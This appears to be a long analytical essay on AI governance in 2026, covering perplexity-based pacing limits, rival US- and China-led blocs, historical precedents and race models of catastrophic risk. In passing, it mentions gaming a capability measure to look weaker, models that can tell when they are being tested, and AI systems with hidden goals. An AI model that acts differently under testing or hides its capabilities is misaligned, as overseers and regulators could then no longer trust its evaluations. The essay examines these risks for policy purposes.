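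Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan objected to perplexity as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. A limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game.

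OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years.

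In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a wider set of limits. Pachocki had acknowledged several of the proposal's weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of a direct link to tests that officials could act on.

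The AI Office could use a perplexity score to judge whether a Chinese model is powerful enough to need close examination, but not whether it would help somebody make a pathogen. The office would also have to trust the score, and checking it requires access to the model from before its final training, which companies seldom release. Pachocki conceded that even publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

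Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements may relate more directly to the danger of losing control of AI, but nobody outside the company can make them. A foreign regulator would need inspectors inside the company or a reason to believe the company's own figures.

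## How far the precedents carry over to AI

Forecasts about AI governance often start from an older case. García-Herrero's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) compares AI with the internet and the telephone network. Others reason from nuclear weapons, and Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Such comparisons mislead if the older case resembles AI only in ways that had little to do with how the older case turned out.

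### The argument in premises

For the rivalries over the Moon, the internet and technical standards, the argument from precedent has this form:

1. The earlier rivalries had certain features, such as a shared treaty or a high cost of using incompatible systems.
2. Those features caused the rivalries to turn out as they did.
3. The rivalry over AI has the same features.
4. The rival AI regimes will therefore probably end the same way.

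Applying the precedents to AI means arguing by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many of them are irrelevant. For example, the United States leads a non-binding declaration in both space and AI, while China's project rests on a binding agreement in both. This close resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because legal form did little to shape events on the Moon.

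The philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions. The shared features must have a causal link to the outcome in the older case, and the new case must not differ in anything essential to that link. Her conditions bear on the second and third premises, which are also the weakest.

The first premise is fairly well supported for the internet and for standards, which have long public records, but less well supported for the Moon, where one side has published few of its rules.

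The second premise is harder to establish because each outcome has several possible causes. China's wireless security standard failed abroad after American pressure, but Wi-Fi was already widespread and the Chinese design was secret, so any of the three could explain the failure. The evidence is better where the same governments treated two subjects differently at the same time. China blocks foreign websites but keeps the internet's common address system. The United States shut Huawei out of its networks but changed its export rules so that American engineers could keep writing standards with Huawei's engineers. Political hostility was the same within each pair, so it cannot explain the difference. The harm a country does itself by separating can, since leaving a common address system or standard does far more harm than blocking a website or a supplier.

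These comparisons support a claim about features of the precedents more than about whole cases, namely that rivals tend to keep a shared system when they would lose a great deal by leaving it. Whether that helps with AI depends on the third premise.

### The four subjects compared

| | Moon | Internet treaties and norms | Technical standards | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | None between the projects, though US law restricts NASA | None, and many states are in both cybercrime treaties | Rare | Washington says partners should not take a substantive part in the rival bloc |
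| Shared floor | Outer Space Treaty | Common protocols, similar lists of crimes, voluntary norms | International standards bodies | Technical standards and UN talks, but no binding safety rule |
| Cost of incompatibility | Low until bases are close together | Very high for addresses, low for content | High unless a gateway exists | High for file formats, low for safety limits |
| Gain from cheating | Moderate, such as first access to ice | Small for addresses, large for state hacking | Usually small | Potentially very large for limits on capability |
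| Ease of observation | Good, since landings are hard to hide | Good for blocked websites, poor for hacking | Good, since faulty devices fail to connect | Fair for large data centres, poor for what a private model can do |
| Role of firms | Mostly contractors | Run networks and hold evidence | Write standards and own patents | Build the models and know most about them |
| Speed of change | Years to decades | Years for a treaty | About ten years per mobile generation | Months |

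AI governance covers several subjects, and the precedents fit some better than others. File formats closely resemble the older technical standards, so precedent is a good guide to them. Limits on dangerous capabilities are very different. A developer loses little when a foreign rival follows different safety rules, could gain a lot by breaking a shared rule, and can hide the breach. Mobile standards and the internet address system, the best examples of rivals staying together, did not have this combination.

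The closest precedent for AI is state hacking, where governments also benefit from violations that others struggle to prove. Rival states agreed on voluntary norms for hacking and merged their talks, but they cannot punish a state that breaks the norms. If this precedent holds, the two AI blocs could fairly easily agree on a text about dangerous models and still behave much as before.

The pace of AI also weakens arguments from gateways and from gradual convergence. American and European drug regulators took 21 years to accept all of each other's inspectorates. A developer releasing three models a year would release 63 in that time. Each new generation of mobile technology gave operators a natural time to change standards together, whereas AI companies release models on their own schedules.

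Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely in how much a party could gain by cheating, but Hatz's review lists other differences, including AI's basis in software, its speed, the dominance of private companies and the difficulty of verification. There is also no agreement on AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because a precedent can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and widen the range of options without predicting anything. The lunar and internet cases are useful in the same way, since they can show that a particular mechanism is possible even where they cannot show how likely it is.

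### Hardware can be fenced off, but models leak

García-Herrero asks which layers of the technology a single government can control. Filters and data rules divided the internet at the surface, but its base layer stayed whole because networks become more valuable as they reach more users. In AI, the base layer can divide because advanced chips, the lithography machines that make them and the fastest memory are physical goods that officials can count and block.

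Models are much harder to contain. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A competitor can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation that leaves almost no trace. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, according to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), and Beijing rejects the accusation. García-Herrero therefore expects an asymmetric split, in which hardware is separate but software still passes between the two sides.

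A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in a little over two hours. Moving and running 100,000 advanced chips, by contrast, requires a seller, freight, a building and a large power supply, and each of these gives a government a chance to notice.

The asymmetry has limits. A copied model still needs chips to run, so a country denied them might serve thousands of users where its rival serves millions. Leaks also take time. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months, and a government that wants the newest capability first may think that lead worth defending. Companies can also withhold closed models immediately, as Anthropic did under the American export order of June 2026. The US Commerce Department later lifted that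 order, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026).

Under rival regimes, control over supply and control over safety may develop differently. Export licences can split the chip market in two, but a safety rule that depends on keeping a model's weights secret fails everywhere if one developer in either bloc publishes them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI on this point with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

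### Whether strategic AI has a regime at all

Max doubts that the concept of a regime complex fits the most important part of AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across many fields, into two kinds. "Low" AGI is commercial and faces regulators, customers and public criticism. "High" AGI is built for defence and intelligence, under state secrecy.

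Max accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex of overlapping standards bodies, laws and company rules. But Max argues that strategic AI "escapes regime complexity altogether", because it consists of opposed military programmes with no shared norms and no way for rivals to check on each other. Max expects "fragmented coexistence", in which cooperation on commercial systems continues alongside unmanaged military competition.

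The explanation is partly psychological. People who deal with each other directly, such as engineers working on a standard, form concrete views of their counterparts, while leaders who judge a rival from a distance rely on abstract images of its intentions. Cooperation among engineers therefore rarely changes how leaders think, and conflict among leaders affects the engineers only when somebody imposes it, for example through sanctions.

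Max takes this account from a 2020 study of relations between the EU and Russia, which found that trade, energy sales and academic exchanges had survived six years of political crisis. Max calls this a stable equilibrium, but it broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil, and Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe. The collapse fits Max's view that leaders spread conflict by deliberate decision, but not the prediction that the two spheres can coexist indefinitely.

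The claim that strategic AI escapes regimes altogether is also too strong. The American and Soviet nuclear forces were rival military programmes, yet both governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One explanation in Hatz's review is that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Max is more persuasive about the present. The blocs have no common rules for military AI, but the division is not hardening, since neither side has a rule that could exclude the other's. Max also expects governments to fight over which systems count as strategic. If they put more of the commercial sector under security rules, as the United States did with advanced chips, there will be less room for ordinary cooperation.

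### Hardening

A forecast that rival blocs will harden depends on three premises. The first is that AI gives its owners lasting power, so the leading states want to keep it from each other. The second is that these states can withhold chips and their best models from third countries. The third is that they will make access conditional on loyalty, which forces those countries to choose a side.

The leaders' statements support the first premise, at least as a description of what they believe. Fortune reported that President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The June order against Anthropic's models supports the second premise. American policy on partners' loyalty changed during 2026. Wong and colleagues recall that in January Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for its members and said that the United States would run out of friends if it applied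 one. By August the State Department had drafted its letter against belonging to both blocs.

China may be pressing countries too, despite its talk of openness. Sources told the *South China Morning Post* that China and the US had each pushed Southeast Asian governments towards their own AI frameworks, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026).

Many of those governments are still avoiding a choice. Only two of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Singapore and the Philippines, had joined Pax Silica by September. A former Malaysian trade minister has said neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Indonesia fits the third premise least well. It belongs to WAICO and has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, yet a data centre in Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027.

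A defender of the forecast can reply that Indonesia supplies only the land and power in Batam, while a company from Australia, a founding member of Pax Silica, will operate the chips. The United States may be willing to put its hardware in a neutral country as long as a trusted company controls it. The defender can also argue that the present freedom is temporary. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, warned that other countries may have little room left once Washington and Beijing settle on their strategies. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, call this the "N-2 problem", meaning that every country except the two leaders depends on one or both of them.

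Open models give these countries another way out. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese models could become the default in much of the world. DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded app in 140 markets within weeks of its release. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it without anyone's permission, but it still needs chips to run the model.

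The industry's structure also discourages exclusion. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that the two blocs recruit from different levels of one supply chain rather than from opposed ideological camps. If so, strict separation would cut some members off from their suppliers or customers.

On this evidence, hardening is most likely for advanced chips and the data centres that use them. It is less certain for membership, and the evidence gives no reason to expect it for safety rules. Kazakhstan could lose an American chip licence even if neither bloc had safety rules that applied to it. Safety rules would harden if, for example, one bloc required developers to give their test records to its regulator and the other classified the same records as state secrets.

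### Convergence

Companies that sell in many countries would rather follow one set of rules, and researchers everywhere can study the same dangers. If both groups influence their governments, the rules should become more alike over time. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites research that found regulation becoming more similar on safety and transparency, while methods and foreign policy diverged.

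Market pressure can produce common practice even without a treaty. A Chinese company that wants European customers must meet EU requirements, and may find it cheaper to apply the same procedures to every model it makes. But this pressure does not affect companies that sell only at home, or military programmes, which have no foreign customers.

The premise that shared science can unite the rules is weaker than it was, because it fails if scientists increasingly work within their own bloc. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) reports that the United States and China have been moving apart for years, both in joint research and in how they use each other's findings. Each is now the centre of its own research cluster. The separation is incomplete, since countries with ties to both still carry knowledge between them.

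A more basic objection is that the governments may not be regulating the same thing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares policy texts from the United States, the EU and China and finds that they use similar words for different concerns. In China, the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which form a single concept linked to political order. A joint promise to make AI "safe" could therefore commit one government to preventing accidents and another to controlling political content as well. The study relies on official texts, which may not match what regulators do. The objection is also weaker for narrow dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, which officials in Beijing and Brussels would understand in much the same way.

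Even if governments agreed on the danger, a limit on AI capabilities would lack the network effects that united mobile standards. A government that complied would still need to know whether its rival was complying too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, lists verification methods and responses to non-compliance among the problems that need more work.

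The terms of a single rulebook would be contentious too. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 work Hatz reviews, conclude that a plan that preserves one country's lead will not look fair to its rival. China could reasonably see a limit based on today's American models as unfair for the same reason.

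The two sides could also converge if one side's products became so common that its rules spread with them and displaced the other's. But a ministry that downloads a Chinese model can remove the model's content controls and apply its own law, so using the model does not mean adopting Chinese regulation.

The forecast is therefore plausible for vocabulary, file formats and management standards, where a company gains by doing what others do. Agreement on binding limits would need a further cause, such as an accident that convinces both governments they could lose control of their own systems.

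### Interoperation

Swing states have the clearest interest in connecting the two systems, because they want to buy from both. Connecting them also often takes few resources. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that economic and security incentives may lead governments to agree on specific technical and regulatory links, and that countries good at arranging mutual recognition could gain influence.

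Tran suggests that because Washington and Beijing cannot credibly verify each other's AI systems, a technically capable middle power could certify the systems' safety and translate between the two sets of rules. Regulators rely on certificates, audits and disclosure because the inner workings of large models are hard to interpret, even for their developers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep them secret. Tran describes three strategies for middle powers, based on South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying commitments, aligning with a great power on some subjects only, and helping to write norms that both sides can accept.

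Tran compares this with the regulation of medicines, which officials approve after trials without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is encouraging, but unlike a medicine, some AI models can tell when they are being tested.

The main objection concerns trust. People whose phones combine American and Chinese navigation signals can see that the gateway works whenever the phone shows the right street, but they can't check a safety certificate this way, because a dangerous model and a safe one may behave identically until somebody misuses them. Hatz describes a 2024 study that found a similar obstacle in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology was, the more sensitive information each side had to expose, and so the more trust it needed.

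Still, a regulator can learn something from a source it only partly trusts. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous. An honest laboratory catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one, while a dishonest laboratory passes every model. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous if it has passed.

| Regulator's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is dishonest | Chance that a model with a pass is dangerous |
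|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 80 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 percent, the same as with no test |

If Singaporean observers watched the test and reduced the regulator's suspicion from 80 to 30 percent, the remaining risk would fall from 8.5 to 4.7 percent. But a regulator that accepts no more than 3 percent would still have to run its own test.

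Both sides would also have to trust the observers. South Korea and Singapore are founding members of Pax Silica, so Beijing might doubt their neutrality. Singapore has some advantages as a broker because it has matched its testing toolkit to American guidance, has hosted American and Chinese researchers, and is considering joining WAICO. But if Washington punished Singapore for joining, the exclusivity condition would rule out one of the few countries able to do the job.

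The blocs will therefore most likely interoperate on content labels, audit documents and research evidence, where a mistake would do little harm. Interoperation on decisions about releasing a dangerous model depends on trust that the blocs have not yet built.

### How much weight a few cases can bear

Three cases would be a small sample even if they were ideal. If 63 percent of such rivalries hardened in the long run, three independent ones would still all avoid hardening about one time in twenty. Three cases without hardening would therefore not rule out that hardening is the usual outcome.

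The actual cases are less informative. The United States and China are leading parties in most of them, so a change in their relations could affect all of them at once. Their outcomes are mixed, so an analyst can choose a precedent to suit a conclusion: mobile standards for convergence, navigation satellites for interoperation, or Huawei's exclusion from American networks for a hardening division. The selection may also exaggerate how often rivalry occurs, because well-known rivalries are easier to find than subjects on which governments never built a second regime.

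The lunar case is also untested, because neither base exists. Nobody has yet had to respect a rival's safety zone or share an ice deposit, so using the Moon to predict the future of AI means relying on a forecast of how the rival blocs will behave there.

Hatz reports similar warnings from researchers who use the nuclear precedent. History does not show what would have happened otherwise, a single case may be exceptional, and the surviving records may be biased. AI is also developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying it.

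### Observations that would favour each forecast

Stating expectations in advance reduces the temptation to fit a precedent to events afterwards. Guey and colleagues did this for WAICO's membership, but left open whether the division between the blocs would last. These observations bear on that question:

| Forecast | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Washington delays a country's chip licences because it joined WAICO, or one bloc forbids sharing test records that the other requires | Singapore joins WAICO and keeps its access to American chips |
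| Convergence | Chinese, European and American law adopt the same limit for the same danger, or joint research recovers | Companies sell in all three markets, but each government keeps its own limit |
| Interoperation | A regulator relies on a test from the other bloc when it decides about a model | Governments announce recognition agreements, but regulators repeat every test |

Some news will look important but won't help distinguish between the three forecasts. Both coalitions can gain signatories whether or not the rules harden, and rivals can issue joint statements about safety without accepting each other's evidence.

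The data centre in Batam is an early test of whether access to American chips depends on loyalty to the United States. If it opens on schedule while Indonesia remains in WAICO, that link will look weaker than official statements suggest. If Washington first demands that Indonesia leave, the evidence that the blocs are hardening will be much stronger, though only for hardware.

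## What a divided regime does to catastrophic risk

A dangerous AI model built in one bloc could harm people in both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats this as a reason for cooperation, since no country can contain AI-related harms within its borders. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on other countries' rules. One careless country can undo everybody else's work on some tasks, though there are others where one capable country can protect the rest.

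### Three ways protection adds up

A public good, such as protection from a worldwide catastrophe, benefits everyone, including people who did not contribute to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good need not add up. In Hirshleifer's classic example of the weakest-link rule, recounted in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, people on an island build dykes against flooding, and the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the world needs only one to succeed.

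Suppose two blocs, A and B, put 5 and 2 units of effort into protection. The table shows how much protection both receive.

| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributes 5, B contributes 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| A raises its effort to 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B raises its effort to 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to relations between countries. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), Barrett's examples are halting ozone depletion for total effort, eradicating polio for the weakest link, and diverting an asteroid for the single best effort.

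The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and more severely under the best-shot rule. This is because an islander with a low dyke gains nothing from a neighbour's higher one, whereas everyone can wait for somebody else to find a vaccine. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions. But the weaker temptation under the weakest-link rule helps little if one islander doesn't believe in the flood, because that person will build a low dyke and the neighbours cannot compensate by raising theirs.

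Preventing the release of a dangerous AI model is closest to the weakest-link case, since nobody can recall a model once one developer has published it. For now, only the few countries with developers near the frontier could release such a model.

Progress in safety research depends mostly on total effort, because more researchers with more computing power should find more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and describes a joint international project with its own computing power and access to models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free riding among the obstacles to collective investment in safety. Two blocs that keep their findings secret waste part of their combined effort by repeating each other's discoveries.

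Finding a defence is a best-shot task, because one laboratory might discover how to detect a model's hidden goals, or one company might write a patch for software that AI agents are attacking. Using the defence is different, because a patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and a bloc that keeps a discovery secret protects only itself. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) includes the way contributions combine among the properties that influence which institutions a public good needs, so one institutional design is unlikely to suit all three AI tasks.

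### Which bloc's precautions matter more

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that bloc A has a 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe each year, bloc B has a 3 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. The probability that neither causes one in a given year is 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603, so the chance that at least one does is 3.97 percent.

| | A's yearly risk | B's yearly risk | Joint yearly risk | Joint risk over ten years |
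|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 3% | 3.97% | 33% |
| A halves its risk | 0.5% | 3% | 3.49% | 30% |
| B halves its risk | 1% | 1.5% | 2.49% | 22% |
| A eliminates its risk | 0% | 3% | 3% | 26% |

Halving B's risk helps about three times as much as halving A's, and A cannot bring the total below 3 percent even by stopping all its own work. Lowering B's risk by a sixth, from 3 to 2.5 percent, would help A about as much as halving its own. A therefore has a selfish reason to share safety methods with B, provided they don't also help B build more capable systems.

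A's precautions still make some difference here, so this is not a pure weakest-link case. Slides from UN DESA (2023), the UN's economic and social department, list a separate "weaker link" category, in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help.

### When projects move to laxer rules

The calculation assumed that A's rules have no effect on B's risk. Suppose each bloc has 100 AI projects, with a yearly risk per project of 0.01 percent in A and 0.03 percent in B, which adds up to roughly 1 percent for A and 3 percent for B, as before. A then halves its risk per project to 0.005 percent, but its new rules are costly, so 20 projects move to B. The 80 projects left in A carry a risk of 0.4 percent and the 120 in B carry 3.6 percent. The total is still about 4 percent, even though A's own risk has fallen by more than half.

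If no projects had moved, the total would have fallen to 3.5 percent. Each project that leaves adds 0.025 percentage points, so A's reform lowers the total if fewer than 20 leave and raises it if more do. The laxer B is, the fewer departures it takes to make the reform harmful. If projects in B carried a risk of 0.1 percent each, six would be enough.

How many developers would move is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", meaning the search for the weakest rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper questions that claim, at least for moves to China. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

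A leading American developer would also find it difficult to switch blocs, because it would need advanced chips that the United States does not let China buy. A move to a neutral country or a more lenient ally is more plausible. Developers can seek out more lenient regulators even under a single law. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to favour the least strict of the EU's national sandboxes, schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision.

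Activity can also shift without anybody moving. If strict rules delay A's products, customers may buy from B instead, giving B's developers more money to expand. B may also catch up technically. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. In the model, some rules lowered the leader's own risk but raised the world's, because they slowed the leader late in the race, when the follower could catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a rule's timing can matter as well as its strictness.

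### A model of the race

Competition may also make developers less careful wherever they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

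A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

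*s* = *µ*/(*en*), and a risk of disaster of 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. If *µ* is 1, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five have an 80 percent chance. A larger *µ* lowers the risk because differences in ability then decide more of the race, and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. With two bitter enemies and *µ* at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if everyone's capability is public. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and matter a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against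 many rivals.

The model is greatly simplified. In it, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other or make agreements. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless team that finishes second does no harm. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and precautions always slow a team down.

Rivals may act more safely when they can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading system gets ahead of safety. If the danger is small, both companies race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that gets far enough ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible.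 Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Secrecy is harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a company that can hide a new system for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, partly because the teams in their model cannot react to what they learn. Since governments can react, Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether the blocs should show each other their capabilities. Seeing that the blocs are nearly tied could still tempt a government to drop its own restraint if it expects none from the other side.

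### Fewer racers or more hostile ones

In the no-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Blocs could reduce the number of teams but raise the enmity between them. Suppose there are six companies, three in each future bloc, with an enmity of 0.4 toward each other, and *µ* is 1.

| | Teams | Average enmity | Risk of disaster |
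|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blocs form | 6 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Each bloc merges its companies, and hostility stays the same | 2 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Each bloc merges its companies, and hostility between blocs doubles | 2 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Nobody merges, and hostility between blocs doubles | 6 | 0.64 | 74% |

The last row extends the model slightly by averaging each company's enmity towards two rivals at home (0.4) and three abroad (0.8). If the companies did merge, enmity would have to triple, to a level above the model's maximum, before the race became as dangerous as it was at the start.

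Pax Silica and WAICO bring governments together, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still compete with one another, and so do Chinese companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players as well. The last row is therefore closest to the present, if the blocs have made the two sides more hostile.

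Rivalry of this kind may damage cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which each side places enormous value on being first would make it much harder to collaborate on essential safety research. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses the Chinese government's slogan of a shared future for humankind, criticises countries that put their own security ahead of common goods through export controls and supply-chain decoupling. Neither paper can show that the blocs caused the hostility, which may instead have led to the blocs.

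Models of competing companies also suggest that having fewer companies racing would be safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets the risk of catastrophe with three racing companies at 75 percent, a figure taken from a published scenario. In its model, the risk is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four or five.

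In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to that pace would cut it to 6 percent. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves each company with the same reason to hurry.

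A bloc's governments could impose a common pace on their own developers, but fear of the other bloc discourages them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives a similar explanation of why companies might race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In her model, however, a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead competitors to slow down too.

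### One central body or several

A single world body could in principle set the same rule for every competitor in the AI race. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, calls global governance a "problematic solution" to existential threats. Cihon and colleagues compared centralised and fragmented regimes in other fields and found arguments for both.

The best arguments for centralisation are power and coordination. The World Trade Organization has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central authority, regimes can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments corrected this only through a much later amendment. AI regimes could conflict similarly if WAICO promoted open-source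 models while another body's safety rule depended on keeping model weights secret.

A single forum is also cheaper to attend. Poorer governments and civil society groups can't send experts to every meeting, and each new body needs its own machine learning specialists, who are hard to recruit.

Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body can also be fragile once it exists. Lobbyists have only one target, a public failure could discredit later attempts, and an ineffective institution may block a better one. Fragmentation does not guarantee protection against lobbying, because the most powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum.

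Broad membership tends to weaken a treaty's rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This trade-off may be less severe for dangerous AI models. Leaving out the United States or China would defeat the treaty's purpose, but leaving out a hundred countries with no frontier developers would add little risk at first. Until more countries can build such models, a strict rule binding only the countries with frontier developers could protect more people than a vague rule binding every country.

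Having several forums also allows forum shopping, as when developed countries moved patent rules from WIPO into trade talks. This can break a deadlock. Supporters of a landmine ban, for example, left stalled talks and wrote their own treaty. But it can also let a government look busy in a forum that has no power. Companies can forum shop too. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms joined an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

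Separate bodies sometimes organise themselves, as when the post-war tariff agreement and many smaller trade deals came together in the World Trade Organization, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, while a badly designed one that governments could not replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether AI bodies contradict each other or cooperate, and whether they fill gaps.

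They also warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only give the great powers another place to argue. That warning fits 2026 well, since the United States rejects centralised international control over AI. For now, the realistic alternative to two blocs is a universal body as weak as the UN's panel and Dialogue, and such a body could not make a reckless developer stop.

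### Experiments and second chances

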